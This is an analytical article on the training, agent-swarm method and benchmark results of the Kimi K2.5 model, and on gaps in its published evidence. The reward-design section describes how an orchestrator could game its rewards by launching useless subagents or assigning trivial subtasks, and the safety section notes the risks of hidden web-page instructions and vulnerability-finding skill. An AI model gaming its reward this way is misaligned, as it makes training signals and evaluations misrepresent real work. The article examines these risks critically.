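The released K2.5 also writes shorter answers than K2 Thinking on six of the seven reasoning tests for which Moonshot gives lengths. The reduction ranges from about 3% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, to 28% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On the seventh, GPQA-Diamond, its answers are about 8% longer. The two models differ in much more than Toggle, so comparing their answer lengths can't confirm the 25% to 30% reduction attributed to Toggle.

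### Running 100,000 tasks at once

The model can answer a mathematics question on its own, but in an agent task it also needs something to act on. To practise fixing a bug, for example, it has to open files, run tests and read the results. Moonshot runs each of these tasks in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model's mistakes can do no damage.

All environments share an interface modelled on the OpenAI Gym library. The model sends an action and gets back an observation, such as the output of a command. Developers build each environment from interchangeable parts, including a set of tools, a judge that supplies the score, and modules that vary the wording of the prompts, so they can use the same judge in many environments or give the same task different tools.

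A program called the Rollout Manager runs up to 100,000 of these tasks at once. This keeps the GPUs busy, because while one task waits for a web page to load or a test to finish, the GPUs generate tokens for others. A task can also start smaller tasks, which Moonshot needed to train the model to direct parallel agents.

Some tasks take far longer than others, and one slow attempt could hold up a whole training step. Moonshot handles this with partial rollouts, a technique from its k1.5 model. The manager pauses unfinished attempts while the training program updates the weights using the finished ones, then resumes the paused attempts in the next round.

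The attempt then contains tokens from two or more versions of the model, which adds to the drift that K2.5's clipping rule has to control. The Ling Team uses a similar method for Ring-1T and discards attempts that have been paused too many times. Moonshot doesn't mention such a limit.

Moonshot says K2.5 inherited K2's training infrastructure with minimal changes. For K2, the inference and training engines took turns on the same GPUs, and passing the trillion-parameter model's updated weights between them took less than 30 seconds.

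The two engines exchange tokens rather than text because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. The model might generate "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", but converting the text back into tokens might produce "unh" and "appy". Training would then adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never generated. The inference engine also records the probability of each token it generates, which the training program needs to detect a mismatch.

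Some agent programs can communicate with a model only through a standard text interface, which doesn't carry this information. For these programs, Moonshot built a go-between called LLM Gateway. The program sends its requests to the gateway as it would to any commercial model, and the gateway records the details that training requires. Moonshot can therefore train K2.5 inside these programs without rewriting them.

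## Training the model to direct parallel agents

An agent trained this way still works alone, making one tool call after another. This is slow on a large research task, and the results accumulate in the model's context window. Moonshot therefore trained K2.5 to act as an orchestrator that divides a task among several subagents, which are other copies of the model working at the same time. Moonshot calls the system Agent Swarm and the training method parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL).

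Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Kimi K2.5* describes a Moonshot demonstration in which a user asked for the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. K2.5 launched 100 subagents, one per niche. Suppose each niche takes five web pages of 4,000 tokens. A single agent would have to open 500 pages in turn and process 2 million tokens, more than seven times what K2.5's context window holds. Each subagent would need only 20,000 tokens for its pages, and if each sent back a 200-token summary, the orchestrator would receive 20,000 tokens in all.

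Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, gives limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per task. A task that reached both limits would average 15 calls per subagent.

### Two new tools

The orchestrator can search the web, browse and run Python like any other K2.5 agent. Moonshot gave it two more tools:

- `create_subagent` takes a name and a system prompt, the standing instructions that define the subagent's role.
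- `assign_task` takes the name of a subagent and a task. The subagent works on the task in its own context window and returns a single message.

The orchestrator writes the agents' system prompts itself instead of choosing from a fixed list of roles. The roles in Moonshot's examples include an AI researcher, a physics researcher and a fact checker.

In the longest example in the technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, a user supplied 32 videos of someone playing the game *Black Myth: Wukong*, 24 hours in total, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator created 32 subagents, one per video. The one assigned to the prologue extracted 82 frames and saved its findings in a file. The orchestrator then read the files, launched nine more subagents to extract short clips, and built the page.

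This example shows the system working on a task far too big for one context window. An instruction file required K2.5 to use parallel subagents for videos of 25 megabytes or more, so the example doesn't show that the model can decide for itself when to divide a task.

### Why the subagents stay frozen

PARL uses the same update rule as the rest of K2.5's reinforcement learning, but it trains only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints from earlier in training. The orchestrator can use their reports, but the tokens in those reports, like those in a web page it reads, don't count in the training objective.

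One reason is that a score for the final answer doesn't show which agent deserves the credit. Suppose three subagents look up the populations of three cities, and the orchestrator has to name the largest. One subagent returns a wrong figure for the smallest city, but the final answer is still right. Rewarding every agent for that answer would make the faulty lookup more likely. When the answer is wrong, the same rule would penalise subagents that did their part well.

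Moonshot also froze the subagents to keep training stable. If they changed, instructions that worked with one version might fail with the next, and the orchestrator would have to keep adapting.

Freezing the subagents also let Moonshot save computation by starting with small models as subagents and switching to larger ones later. The orchestrator could learn the basics of dividing a task while the small models did the searching.

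The drawback is that the subagents never learn to work for an orchestrator, for instance by writing more useful reports. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach with a four-billion-parameter model. Training updates both the lead agent and its parallel subagents, up to ten of them, which all share the same weights. Every agent in an attempt receives the same score.

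Moonshot AI tested the model on WideSearch, a set of 200 requests to collect facts from the web into tables. The main measure, item F1, combines the share of the model's table entries that are correct with the share of all correct entries that it found. Training raised the multi-agent system's score from 31.2 to 40.0.

The researchers then used the trained small model as only the orchestrator or only the subagents, with the untrained model in the other role. Item F1 improved by about the same amount either way, and it improved most when the trained model had both roles. K2.5's subagents had less to gain, since they came from a much larger model that had already gone through other training. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their shared score doesn't show whether a task was badly divided or badly executed, which is the problem Moonshot wanted to avoid.

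*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a method closer to Moonshot's. It trains a four-billion-parameter model to pass parts of mathematics problems to three larger models, with up to four calls in parallel.

### The reward and its two temporary parts

The orchestrator's score for an attempt is

*r* = *λ*₁ × *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(perf).

- *r*(parallel) rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents.
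- *r*(finish) depends on the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete.
- *r*(perf) measures how good the final result is.
- *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the weight of the first two parts, and both shrink to zero during training.

The parallel reward is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to do all the work itself. An orchestrator that has never directed other agents divides tasks badly, so at first it does better by working alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning would strengthen that habit, and the model would never get enough practice to divide tasks well.

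However, the orchestrator can easily exploit a reward for creating subagents by doing all the work itself and launching many subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism, and the finish reward is meant to prevent it.

The following numbers are invented, with both weights at 0.2. They show the average reward for three kinds of behaviour early in training.

| Behaviour | *r*(parallel) | *r*(finish) | *r*(perf) | Result only | With parallel reward | With both |
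|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Works alone, launches useless subagents | 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Divides the task, still clumsily | 1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

If the model is rewarded only for the result, dividing the task among subagents scores lower than working alone or launching useless subagents. With the parallel reward added, dividing the task scores higher than working alone, but launching useless subagents scores highest. Dividing the task scores highest only when both extra rewards are included.

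Both weights on the extra rewards have to shrink. Otherwise, the orchestrator would get more reward for creating subagents even when one search could answer the question. Once the weights reach zero, dividing a task increases the reward only if it leads to a better result or keeps the attempt within its step limit. By then, the orchestrator should have had enough practice for that to happen often.

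An orchestrator could also exploit the finish reward by assigning trivial subtasks that always succeed. Moonshot doesn't explain how it decides whether a subtask is finished, or disclose the reward weights and how quickly they shrink. It reports no runs without the extra rewards or with trainable subagents. Its training curves show accuracy and the number of parallel agents rising together, which fits its account but doesn't show that each part of the method was necessary.

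These gaps make the method hard to reproduce. The Swarm Corporation, which is not Moonshot, offers a free software package called *PARL* (2026) and describes it as the official open-source implementation. Its reward covers creating subagents and success but leaves out the finish reward. The weight on parallelism falls from 0.1 to zero. The package includes a simulation of how the reward changes during training, but no trained model or test results.

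### Tasks that one agent can't finish in time

Moonshot also chose training tasks that are hard to complete one step at a time. Some require a wide search through many independent sources. Others require a deep search, in which the model follows several lines of reasoning and combines them only at the end. Moonshot added tasks that resemble users' real work, in which the model analyzes long documents or downloads many files.

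The step limit encourages parallel work, though the prompts contain no instruction to do it. Suppose the task is to find the opening hours and ticket prices of 60 museums, each museum takes four steps, and the limit is 100 steps. A single agent would need 240 steps, so it would reach the limit after 25 museums. Ten subagents working in parallel could cover six museums each in 24 steps.

The tool descriptions are less neutral than the prompts. In the version Moonshot published for its tests, the description of `assign_task` recommends launching several agents at once "whenever possible, to maximize performance". Moonshot doesn't say whether the orchestrator had the same description during training.

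The Kimi Team writes that K2.5 learns whether, when and how to work in parallel. Learning whether to do so is hard because the training tasks favour parallel work, so dividing the work is nearly always right. The model would also need many tasks on which subagents are wasteful, and Moonshot doesn't describe any in this part of the training.

### Counting critical steps

The example with the museums only works if the limit applies to elapsed time rather than total work. Moonshot therefore counts critical steps, an idea from parallel computing, where the longest chain of dependent operations determines how soon a program can finish. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of subagents and waits for all of them. The count is

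critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent),

where the sum runs over the stages.

Suppose the orchestrator spends one step planning, launches three subagents that take 10, 20 and 12 steps, and spends one step on the answer. Launching the group is also a step, so the count is 1 + (1 + 20) + 1 = 23. The total number of steps is 1 + 1 + 42 + 1 = 45. Other ways of organising the same 42 steps of subagent work give different counts:

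| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 and 12, one after another | 47 | 47 |
| 10, 20 and 12 in parallel | 23 | 45 |
| 14, 14 and 14 in parallel | 17 | 45 |
| 10, 10, 10 and 12 in parallel | 15 | 45 |
| 10, 20 and 12 in parallel, plus a useless subagent with 5 | 23 | 50 |

The measure rewards dividing the work evenly. In the fourth row, the orchestrator saves eight critical steps by splitting the 20-step job in two. The useless subagent in the last row does not lower the count, so the measure gives the orchestrator no reason to create one.

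But once *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are zero, nothing in the published PARL reward discourages the orchestrator from wasting work in parallel. The useless subagent takes five steps but adds none to the count of critical steps. The count also treats all steps as equally long, although loading a large PDF can take much longer than a web search.

### Results with and without the swarm

Moonshot tested K2.5 with and without subagents on three benchmarks. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers take many searches to find. WideSearch, which Xu and colleagues used, consists of requests for tables. The third benchmark, Moonshot's own, covers open-ended web research, bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

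| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 Agent Swarm | Gain | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 | 37.0 |
| WideSearch (item F1) | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 | 76.2 |
| In-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 | 45.8 |

The swarm also scored 78.4 on BrowseComp, compared with 77.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The difference is about six questions out of 1,266, and Moonshot ran the swarm on the test only once, so the two are effectively tied. The WideSearch scores are averages of four runs. Moonshot designed the in-house tasks to reward parallel work, and outsiders can't check them.

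The large gain on BrowseComp is partly due to the comparison Moonshot chose. In the run that scored 60.6, any task that overflowed the context window counted as a failure. Moonshot also tested a single agent with discard-all, which deletes the accumulated history whenever it passes a token limit, and that agent scored 74.9. Managing one agent's context therefore produced 14.3 of the 17.8 points, and the swarm added the other 3.5.

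Moonshot reasonably calls the swarm a form of context management too. Each subagent starts with an empty window and returns only its findings, so the orchestrator keeps an overview of the task, which discard-all would delete. The Kimi Team reports that the swarm needed far fewer critical steps than discard-all on BrowseComp. On this benchmark, the swarm's main advantage over a well-managed single agent may be speed.

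Moonshot doesn't report a WideSearch score for a single agent with context management. Tasks that overflowed the context window also counted as failures on this benchmark, so part of the 6.3-point gain may come from avoiding those failures.

Moonshot also doesn't report results for a K2.5 with subagents but without PARL training. Such a model might already do well, because even an untrained orchestrator benefits from the extra context. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the untrained four-billion-parameter model scored 20.1 on WideSearch working alone and 31.2 with subagents. That is a gain of 11.1 points, and training then added another 8.8. Training mattered more with larger groups. When the number of subagents rose to ten, the trained model kept improving, but the untrained model got worse, probably because it couldn't reconcile the subagents' conflicting reports.

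### Time saved and cost left out

On WideSearch, Moonshot compared how long the two set-ups took to reach a given item F1, in multiples of an unspecified baseline.

| Target item F1 | Single agent | Agent Swarm | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 1.8 | about 0.6 | 3 times |
| 70% | over 7.0 | about 1.6 | 4.5 times |

The swarm's time rose by a factor of about 2.7 between the two targets, although the Kimi Team describes it as "near-constant". The single agent's time rose by a factor of almost four, so the swarm scales better.

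It is unclear whether Moonshot measured time. It calls the quantity execution time in the technical report, but in the launch post it describes a 3 to 4.5-fold reduction in critical steps, "translating to" a reduction of up to 4.5-fold in wall-clock time. The two reductions would match only if steps took equally long in both set-ups, and each step could easily be slower with dozens of agents sharing the same GPUs. Moonshot also claims in the launch post that running time fell by 80% in internal tests, which would make the swarm five times as fast, but it gives no details of those tests.

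Moonshot doesn't report how many tokens or total steps the swarm uses, or how much it costs to run. These figures could be much higher than for a single agent. If 20 subagents worked the whole time and finished 4.5 times faster than a single agent, they would do about 4.4 times as much work.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared the cost and results of having OpenAI's Codex build whole programs from scratch with and without subagents. On a random sample of tasks, the programs built with subagents cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much, but their pass rate on hidden tests was only about 1 to 5 percentage points higher. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

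Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but often for reasons that had little to do with parallel work. When rebuilding a database tool, a single agent stopped after its program passed 47% of the tests, while an agent with subagents reached 77%. The researchers then told the single agent to try out the original program thoroughly first, and it reached 75% at much lower cost than with subagents.

Code is harder for parallel agents than web research, because the parts of a program depend on one another and entries in a table mostly don't. K2.5's swarm may therefore still be good value on WideSearch, but the study shows why Moonshot should have compared it with a single agent on the same budget.

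### Tests by outsiders

In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) considers Kimi the clearest public example of an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang treats the limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 steps as Moonshot AI's own figures, which nobody had independently reproduced.

The most extensive outside test gave less favorable results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Moonshot's in-house benchmark, tested how well ten models directed subagents on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each.

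| Task | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | K2.5's rank of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 12.05 | 30.36 | 38.67 | 9 |
| Batch download | 36.48 | 79.45 | 87.84 | 8 |
| Finding the cause of a system failure | 8.82 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 2 |
| Treasure hunt on an unknown map | 8.33 | 1.08 | 10.33 | 2 |
| Average of all eight | 32.81 | 40.38 | 50.49 | 9 |

K2.5's low scores on wide search and batch downloads are surprising, because Moonshot trained it on both kinds of task. But K2.5 had learned to direct different subagents with different tools. In this test, the orchestrator couldn't use search or other tools itself, and it had to choose its subagents from a pool of smaller models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. All ten models faced the same restrictions, so K2.5's low scores suggest that its skill at directing agents doesn't carry over well to unfamiliar software. They don't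 contradict Moonshot's scores for its own system.

K2.5 also ran more subagents at once than any other model in the test, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Gao and colleagues conclude that dividing the work well matters more than the number of agents. The results are consistent with PARL having taught K2.5 to work in parallel more reliably than to divide tasks well, though a single benchmark can't establish that.

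Simon Willison, an early user, described a smaller experiment in a post also titled *Kimi K2.5*. He asked the model to break a software plug-in into ten tasks for parallel coding agents. It produced ten realistic tasks and worked out how they depended on one another, but Willison didn't have agents carry out the plan.

Sergey Alexashenko, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had the swarm compile a spreadsheet. It seemed to get about 800 cells right, but in a horrible format that made later edits almost impossible. The orchestrator had divided the work by rows, so each subagent filled in every column for its own rows, using slightly different column definitions. Dividing the work by columns, or giving every subagent the same definitions, could have avoided this. Counting critical steps wouldn't reveal such a mistake, because the work can be evenly divided among subagents and still produce inconsistent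 rows.

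## Test results at release and from outside evaluators

Moonshot's technical report, which followed K2.5's release in January 2026, gives scores on more than 40 benchmarks and compares K2.5 with the leading models of that month: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. K2.5 was close behind these three on most tests and ahead on some, particularly in reading documents and following long videos. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

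### The released files

Moonshot released only the final K2.5 model, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how much developers disclose, found no base model weights or training code for its entry *Kimi K2.5*. For K2, Moonshot had released both K2-Base and K2-Instruct. With a K2.5 base model, outsiders could have compared it with K2-Base to see the effect of the joint training on text and images.

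The modified MIT licence covers the code and the weights and allows commercial use. Willison quotes its one added condition: a product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than US$20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface.

According to the model card on Hugging Face, K2.5 uses the same four-bit weight format as K2 Thinking. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, so each small group of weights shares a scaling factor that stretches those values to the right range. Willison gives the size of the download as 595 gigabytes, which fits the following breakdown:

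| Part | Weights (billions) | Storage | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts | 1,014.7 | 4 bits each | 507 |
| Their scaling factors | | 16 bits per 32 weights | 63 |
| Rest of the language model | 11.7 | 16 bits each | 23 |
| Vision encoder and projector | 0.5 | 16 bits each | 1 |
| Sum | | | about 595 |

The group size of 32 is an assumption, but the sum matches almost exactly. Willison expected that two $10,000 Mac Studio computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory, could run the four-bit version.

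Moonshot corrected the release two days later. The template that formats conversations used the wrong marker for the start of an image, and a default system prompt caused unexpected behaviour. Anyone who tested the downloaded files on images before the fix may have got worse results than the model was capable of. Video results were even harder to check, because Moonshot at first supported video only through its own online service.

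### Did vision cost text ability?

In Moonshot's small experiment, adding images partway through training temporarily lowered text scores. The best available check for a lasting loss in K2.5 is to compare it with the text-only K2 Thinking. The scores and average answer lengths come from the technical report, *Kimi K2.5*.

| Test | K2 Thinking | K2.5 | Gain | Tokens, K2 Thinking | Tokens, K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
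| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.5 | 96.1 | 1.6 | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (the same) | 89.4 | 95.4 | 6.0 | 35,000 | 27,000 |
| HMMT, November 2025 (the same) | 89.2 | 91.1 | 1.9 | 32,000 | 24,000 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 78.6 | 81.8 | 3.2 | 37,000 | 36,000 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.6 | 85.0 | 2.4 | 25,000 | 18,000 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.5 | 87.6 | 3.1 | 13,000 | 14,000 |
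| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 23.9 | 31.5 | 7.6 | 29,000 | 24,000 |

K2.5 scored higher on all seven tests, usually with shorter answers. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions from many fields, is the largest and most reliable. The text part has about 2,150 questions, so K2.5 got roughly 160 more right. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 1.6 points is about half a problem per attempt. Moonshot averaged this score over 64 attempts according to the technical report, or 32 according to the launch post, also titled *Kimi K2.5*.

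The comparison rules out a large loss of text ability on this kind of task. It can't show that the images did no harm, because the extra text training and different reinforcement learning could have offset some of it. For example, the GPQA-Diamond score would show the same three-point gain if image training had lowered it by two points and everything else had raised it by five.

All seven tests also measure reasoning. Image training changes the same expert weights that store facts, so factual recall could suffer without affecting these scores much. Moonshot reports that K2.5 scored 36.9 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, but gives no score for K2 Thinking. K2.5 was slightly behind GPT-5.2 (38.9) and far behind Gemini 3 Pro (72.1).

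Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published K2.5's results on its AA-Omniscience test in a launch-day post, *Kimi K2.5*. The test measures how often a model makes up an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. This hallucination rate fell from 74% for K2 Thinking to 64% for K2.5.

A rate of 64% doesn't mean that 64% of all answers were wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, with the rest being refusals to guess. K2.5's overall score was −11, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If *a* is the share of right answers, then

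*a* − 0.64 × (1 − *a*) = −0.11,

which gives *a* ≈ 0.32. K2.5 therefore answered about 32% of the questions correctly and 43% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 24% or so. It was less inclined to bluff than K2 Thinking, but it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. K2.5 scored 148.4 and K2 Thinking scored 146.1. This modest improvement is consistent with Moonshot's own scores.

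Moonshot's launch post reports that K2.5 improved on K2 Thinking by 59.3% and 24.3% on two internal benchmarks of office work, but the chart's text description gives 71.2% and 39.0%. Moonshot doesn't explain how it calculated either pair of numbers, and outsiders can't run the tests.

### Images, video, code and computer use

The table below shows some of Moonshot's results. Moonshot itself measured the scores marked with an asterisk, and a dash means it gave no score.

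| Test | K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | | | | |
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions) | 78.5 | 74.0 | 79.5* | 81.0 | 69.3 |
| MathVision (mathematics with diagrams) | 84.2 | 77.1* | 83.0 | 86.1* | 74.6 |
| CharXiv (charts from research papers) | 77.5 | 67.2* | 82.1 | 81.4 | 66.1 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 92.3 | 86.5* | 80.7* | 90.3* | 87.5 |
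| InfoVQA (infographics) | 92.6 | 76.9* | 84* | 57.2* | 89.5 |
| BabyVision (basic visual skills) | 36.5 | 14.2 | 34.4 | 49.7 | 22.2 |
| ZeroBench (very hard puzzles) | 9 | 3* | 9* | 8* | 4* |
| ZeroBench with tools | 11 | 9* | 7* | 12* | 3* |
| **Video** | | | | | |
| VideoMMMU (learning from lectures) | 86.6 | 84.4* | 85.9 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| MotionBench (fine movements) | 70.4 | 60.3* | 64.8* | 70.3 | – |
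| LVBench (long videos) | 75.9 | 57.3 | – | 73.5* | 63.6 |
| **Coding** | | | | | |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 76.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 50.7 | 55.4* | 55.6 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 50.8 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 54.2 | – |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 85.0 | 82.2* | – | 87.4* | – |
| **Computer use** | | | | | |
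| OSWorld-Verified (desktop programs) | 63.3 | 66.3 | 8.6* | 20.7* | 38.1 |
| WebArena (websites) | 58.9 | 63.4* | – | – | 26.4* |

Moonshot lists 21 image and video results. K2.5 scored highest on nine and tied for first on one. Gemini 3 Pro led on another nine and GPT-5.2 on two. K2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on all 21. It also beat Qwen3-VL, then one of the best open-weight vision models, wherever Moonshot gives a score for both.

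K2.5 did best at reading documents. It was weaker on BabyVision, where it scored 13 points below Gemini. BabyVision's tasks depend on basic perception and can't easily be solved through language.

MotionBench tests rapid movement, where K2.5's averaging of every four frames could hurt performance most. K2.5 tied with Gemini for first place, so the averaging can't have hurt it badly, though the model might have done better without it. On LVBench, where averaging helps by making room for more frames, K2.5 led Gemini by 2.4 points.

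Claude beat K2.5 on seven of Moonshot's nine coding tests. Its 4.1-point lead on SWE-Bench Verified equals about 20 of the test's 500 problems. K2.5 beat DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, on all eight coding tests for which Moonshot lists DeepSeek's score.

On ZeroBench, K2.5 scored 9% without tools and 11% with them. In Moonshot's own results, GPT-5.2 also scored 9% without tools, and Gemini scored 12% with them. These scores don't support the Kimi Team's description of K2.5 as "substantially ahead of competing models". The benchmark has 100 main questions, so each percentage point is one question.

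### Conditions that affected the comparison

GPT-5.2 failed to return an answer to about 10% of Moonshot's vision requests, even after three retries. Moonshot counted these failures as wrong answers and says the resulting scores probably underestimate GPT-5.2.

Dividing GPT-5.2's scores by 0.9 roughly corrects for the failures, if they affected easy and hard questions equally. Its OCRBench score would rise from 80.7 to 89.7, cutting K2.5's lead from 11.6 points to 2.6. On MathVista, another test of mathematics with images, GPT-5.2 would rise from 82.8 to 92.0 and overtake K2.5's 90.1. But the correction may be too large, because it would raise GPT-5.2's MMMU-Pro score to 88.3, while Artificial Analysis found that both models scored about 75%.

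Some of the other scores look too low to measure a model's ability fairly. Gemini scored 90.3 on OCRBench but only 57.2 on InfoVQA, although both depend heavily on reading text in images. Answers in an unexpected format could explain the gap, but Moonshot doesn't comment on it. It's also unclear which InfoVQA questions Moonshot used, because the model card and the technical report list identical scores, but the card says they are from the validation set and the report says they are from the test set.

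The OSWorld scores have a similar problem. At each step, a model received recent screenshots and had to write a thought, an action and a line of code that moved the mouse or typed text, all in Moonshot's prescribed format. GPT-5.2 completed 8.6% of the tasks, while Moonshot's report gives 42.9% for Operator, an OpenAI agent based on the much older o3 model. GPT-5.2's low score therefore probably reflects trouble with the format more than an inability to use a computer. The comparison between K2.5's 63.3% and Claude's 66.3% is more useful, though with one attempt per task, the three-point gap could be chance.

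Moonshot's test conditions could have raised or lowered K2.5's coding scores. On the three SWE-Bench tests, K2.5 did best with its reasoning mode off, and Moonshot reported those scores. Moonshot ran these tests with its own agent software and instructions written for the benchmark. It also switched reasoning off for Terminal-Bench, because its method of managing long reasoning histories didn't work with that benchmark's standard software. K2.5 might have scored higher there with reasoning on. The model card labels K2.5's entire column "Thinking", which is wrong for these four tests.

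Tools made a surprisingly large difference on the full version of HLE, which includes questions with images:

| | K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 30.1 | 30.8 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| With tools | 50.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Gain | 20.1 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 8.3 |

K2.5 went from last place to first once it could search the web and run Python. One would expect this from a model trained heavily to use tools, but the set-up may also have helped. Moonshot told K2.5 in the prompt that the problem was very difficult and that it had to use tools. When the context window filled up, the software deleted old search results and kept the model's reasoning. Moonshot took rival models' scores from published results, so those models may have had different tools and prompts. Moonshot blocked access to Hugging Face during the test so that K2.5 couldn't look up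 the answers there.

K2.5's answers also used about 40% to 100% more tokens than Gemini's on the seven text tests in the comparison with K2 Thinking, and it scored lower than Gemini on all but AIME. Different models split text into tokens differently, so the counts aren't exactly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

### Rankings by outside evaluators

Artificial Analysis called K2.5 the new leader among open-weight models, behind only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It measured K2.5 at 75% on MMMU-Pro, compared with the 78.5% Moonshot reported. In its results, K2.5 was slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro and level with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, whereas Moonshot reported a 4.5-point lead over Claude. The outside test therefore supports K2.5's place among the leading vision models, but not its clear lead over Claude on this benchmark.

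Artificial Analysis tested K2.5 as an agent with GDPval-AA, in which models prepare presentations, analyses and other realistic office work. All models use the same software to browse the web and run commands. K2.5 received an Elo rating of 1,309, behind only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The rating implies that K2.5's output would win 66% of comparisons against output from GLM-4.7, the previous open-weight leader.

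Running K2.5 through the company's full set of tests cost $371, less than a quarter of the cost of Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 but more than five times that of DeepSeek-V3.2. K2.5 generated about 82 million reasoning tokens, compared with 95 million for K2 Thinking. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* lists a price of $3 per million output tokens. At that price, the reasoning accounts for about $246, or two-thirds of the total.

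Epoch AI's index gives a similar ranking. The ranges are Epoch's confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | Index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | 151.2–160.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 146.6–155.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.4 | 145.5–154.7 |
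| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 144.4–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.6 | 143.6–152.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 143.0–151.6 |

K2.5 falls between o3 and GPT-5, which puts it roughly six to nine months behind OpenAI. The intervals overlap heavily, so small gaps, such as the one between K2.5 and Claude, mean little. But every interval extends about twice as far upwards as downwards, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is about the scale itself and affects all the models alike. If so, the order of the models is more certain than the overlap suggests.

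K2.5 did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where it reportedly scored 11.8%. Each puzzle in the benchmark gives the model a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require hardly any knowledge, and a model can't solve them by recalling a standard method. The gap between this score and K2.5's 96% on AIME suggests that it was much better at familiar kinds of problem than at unfamiliar ones.

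Newer models soon scored higher. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 60.4% in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

Outside tests of an open-weight model have an extra source of error, because many companies host the same weights and some set them up badly. Moonshot publishes a program, Kimi Vendor Verifier, to check those companies' services, and recommends its own service to anyone who wants to reproduce its scores.

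### Safety

Moonshot's technical report contains no safety evaluation. It doesn't report how often K2.5 refuses dangerous requests, how well those refusals withstand attempts to get around them, or whether hidden instructions on a web page can mislead the model while it browses. The last risk is especially relevant because Moonshot trained K2.5 to work through hundreds of web pages and run code. Moonshot also can't monitor copies of the model that run on other people's computers, or recall them if someone discovers a serious problem.

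One of the capability tests, CyberGym, does bear on misuse. A model receives a general description of a known weakness in real open-source software and has to find it. K2.5 scored 41.3, compared with 50.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Moonshot presents this as a strength in security analysis. Defenders can use the skill to find and fix weaknesses, but attackers can use it too, and Moonshot doesn't discuss how it weighed these uses before releasing the weights.

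The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated K2.5's predecessor, K2 Thinking, on cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1. On cyber and software tasks that required the model to act as an agent, K2 Thinking was behind leading American models, including older ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

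CAISI also found that K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese were heavily censored, at rates similar to those of DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

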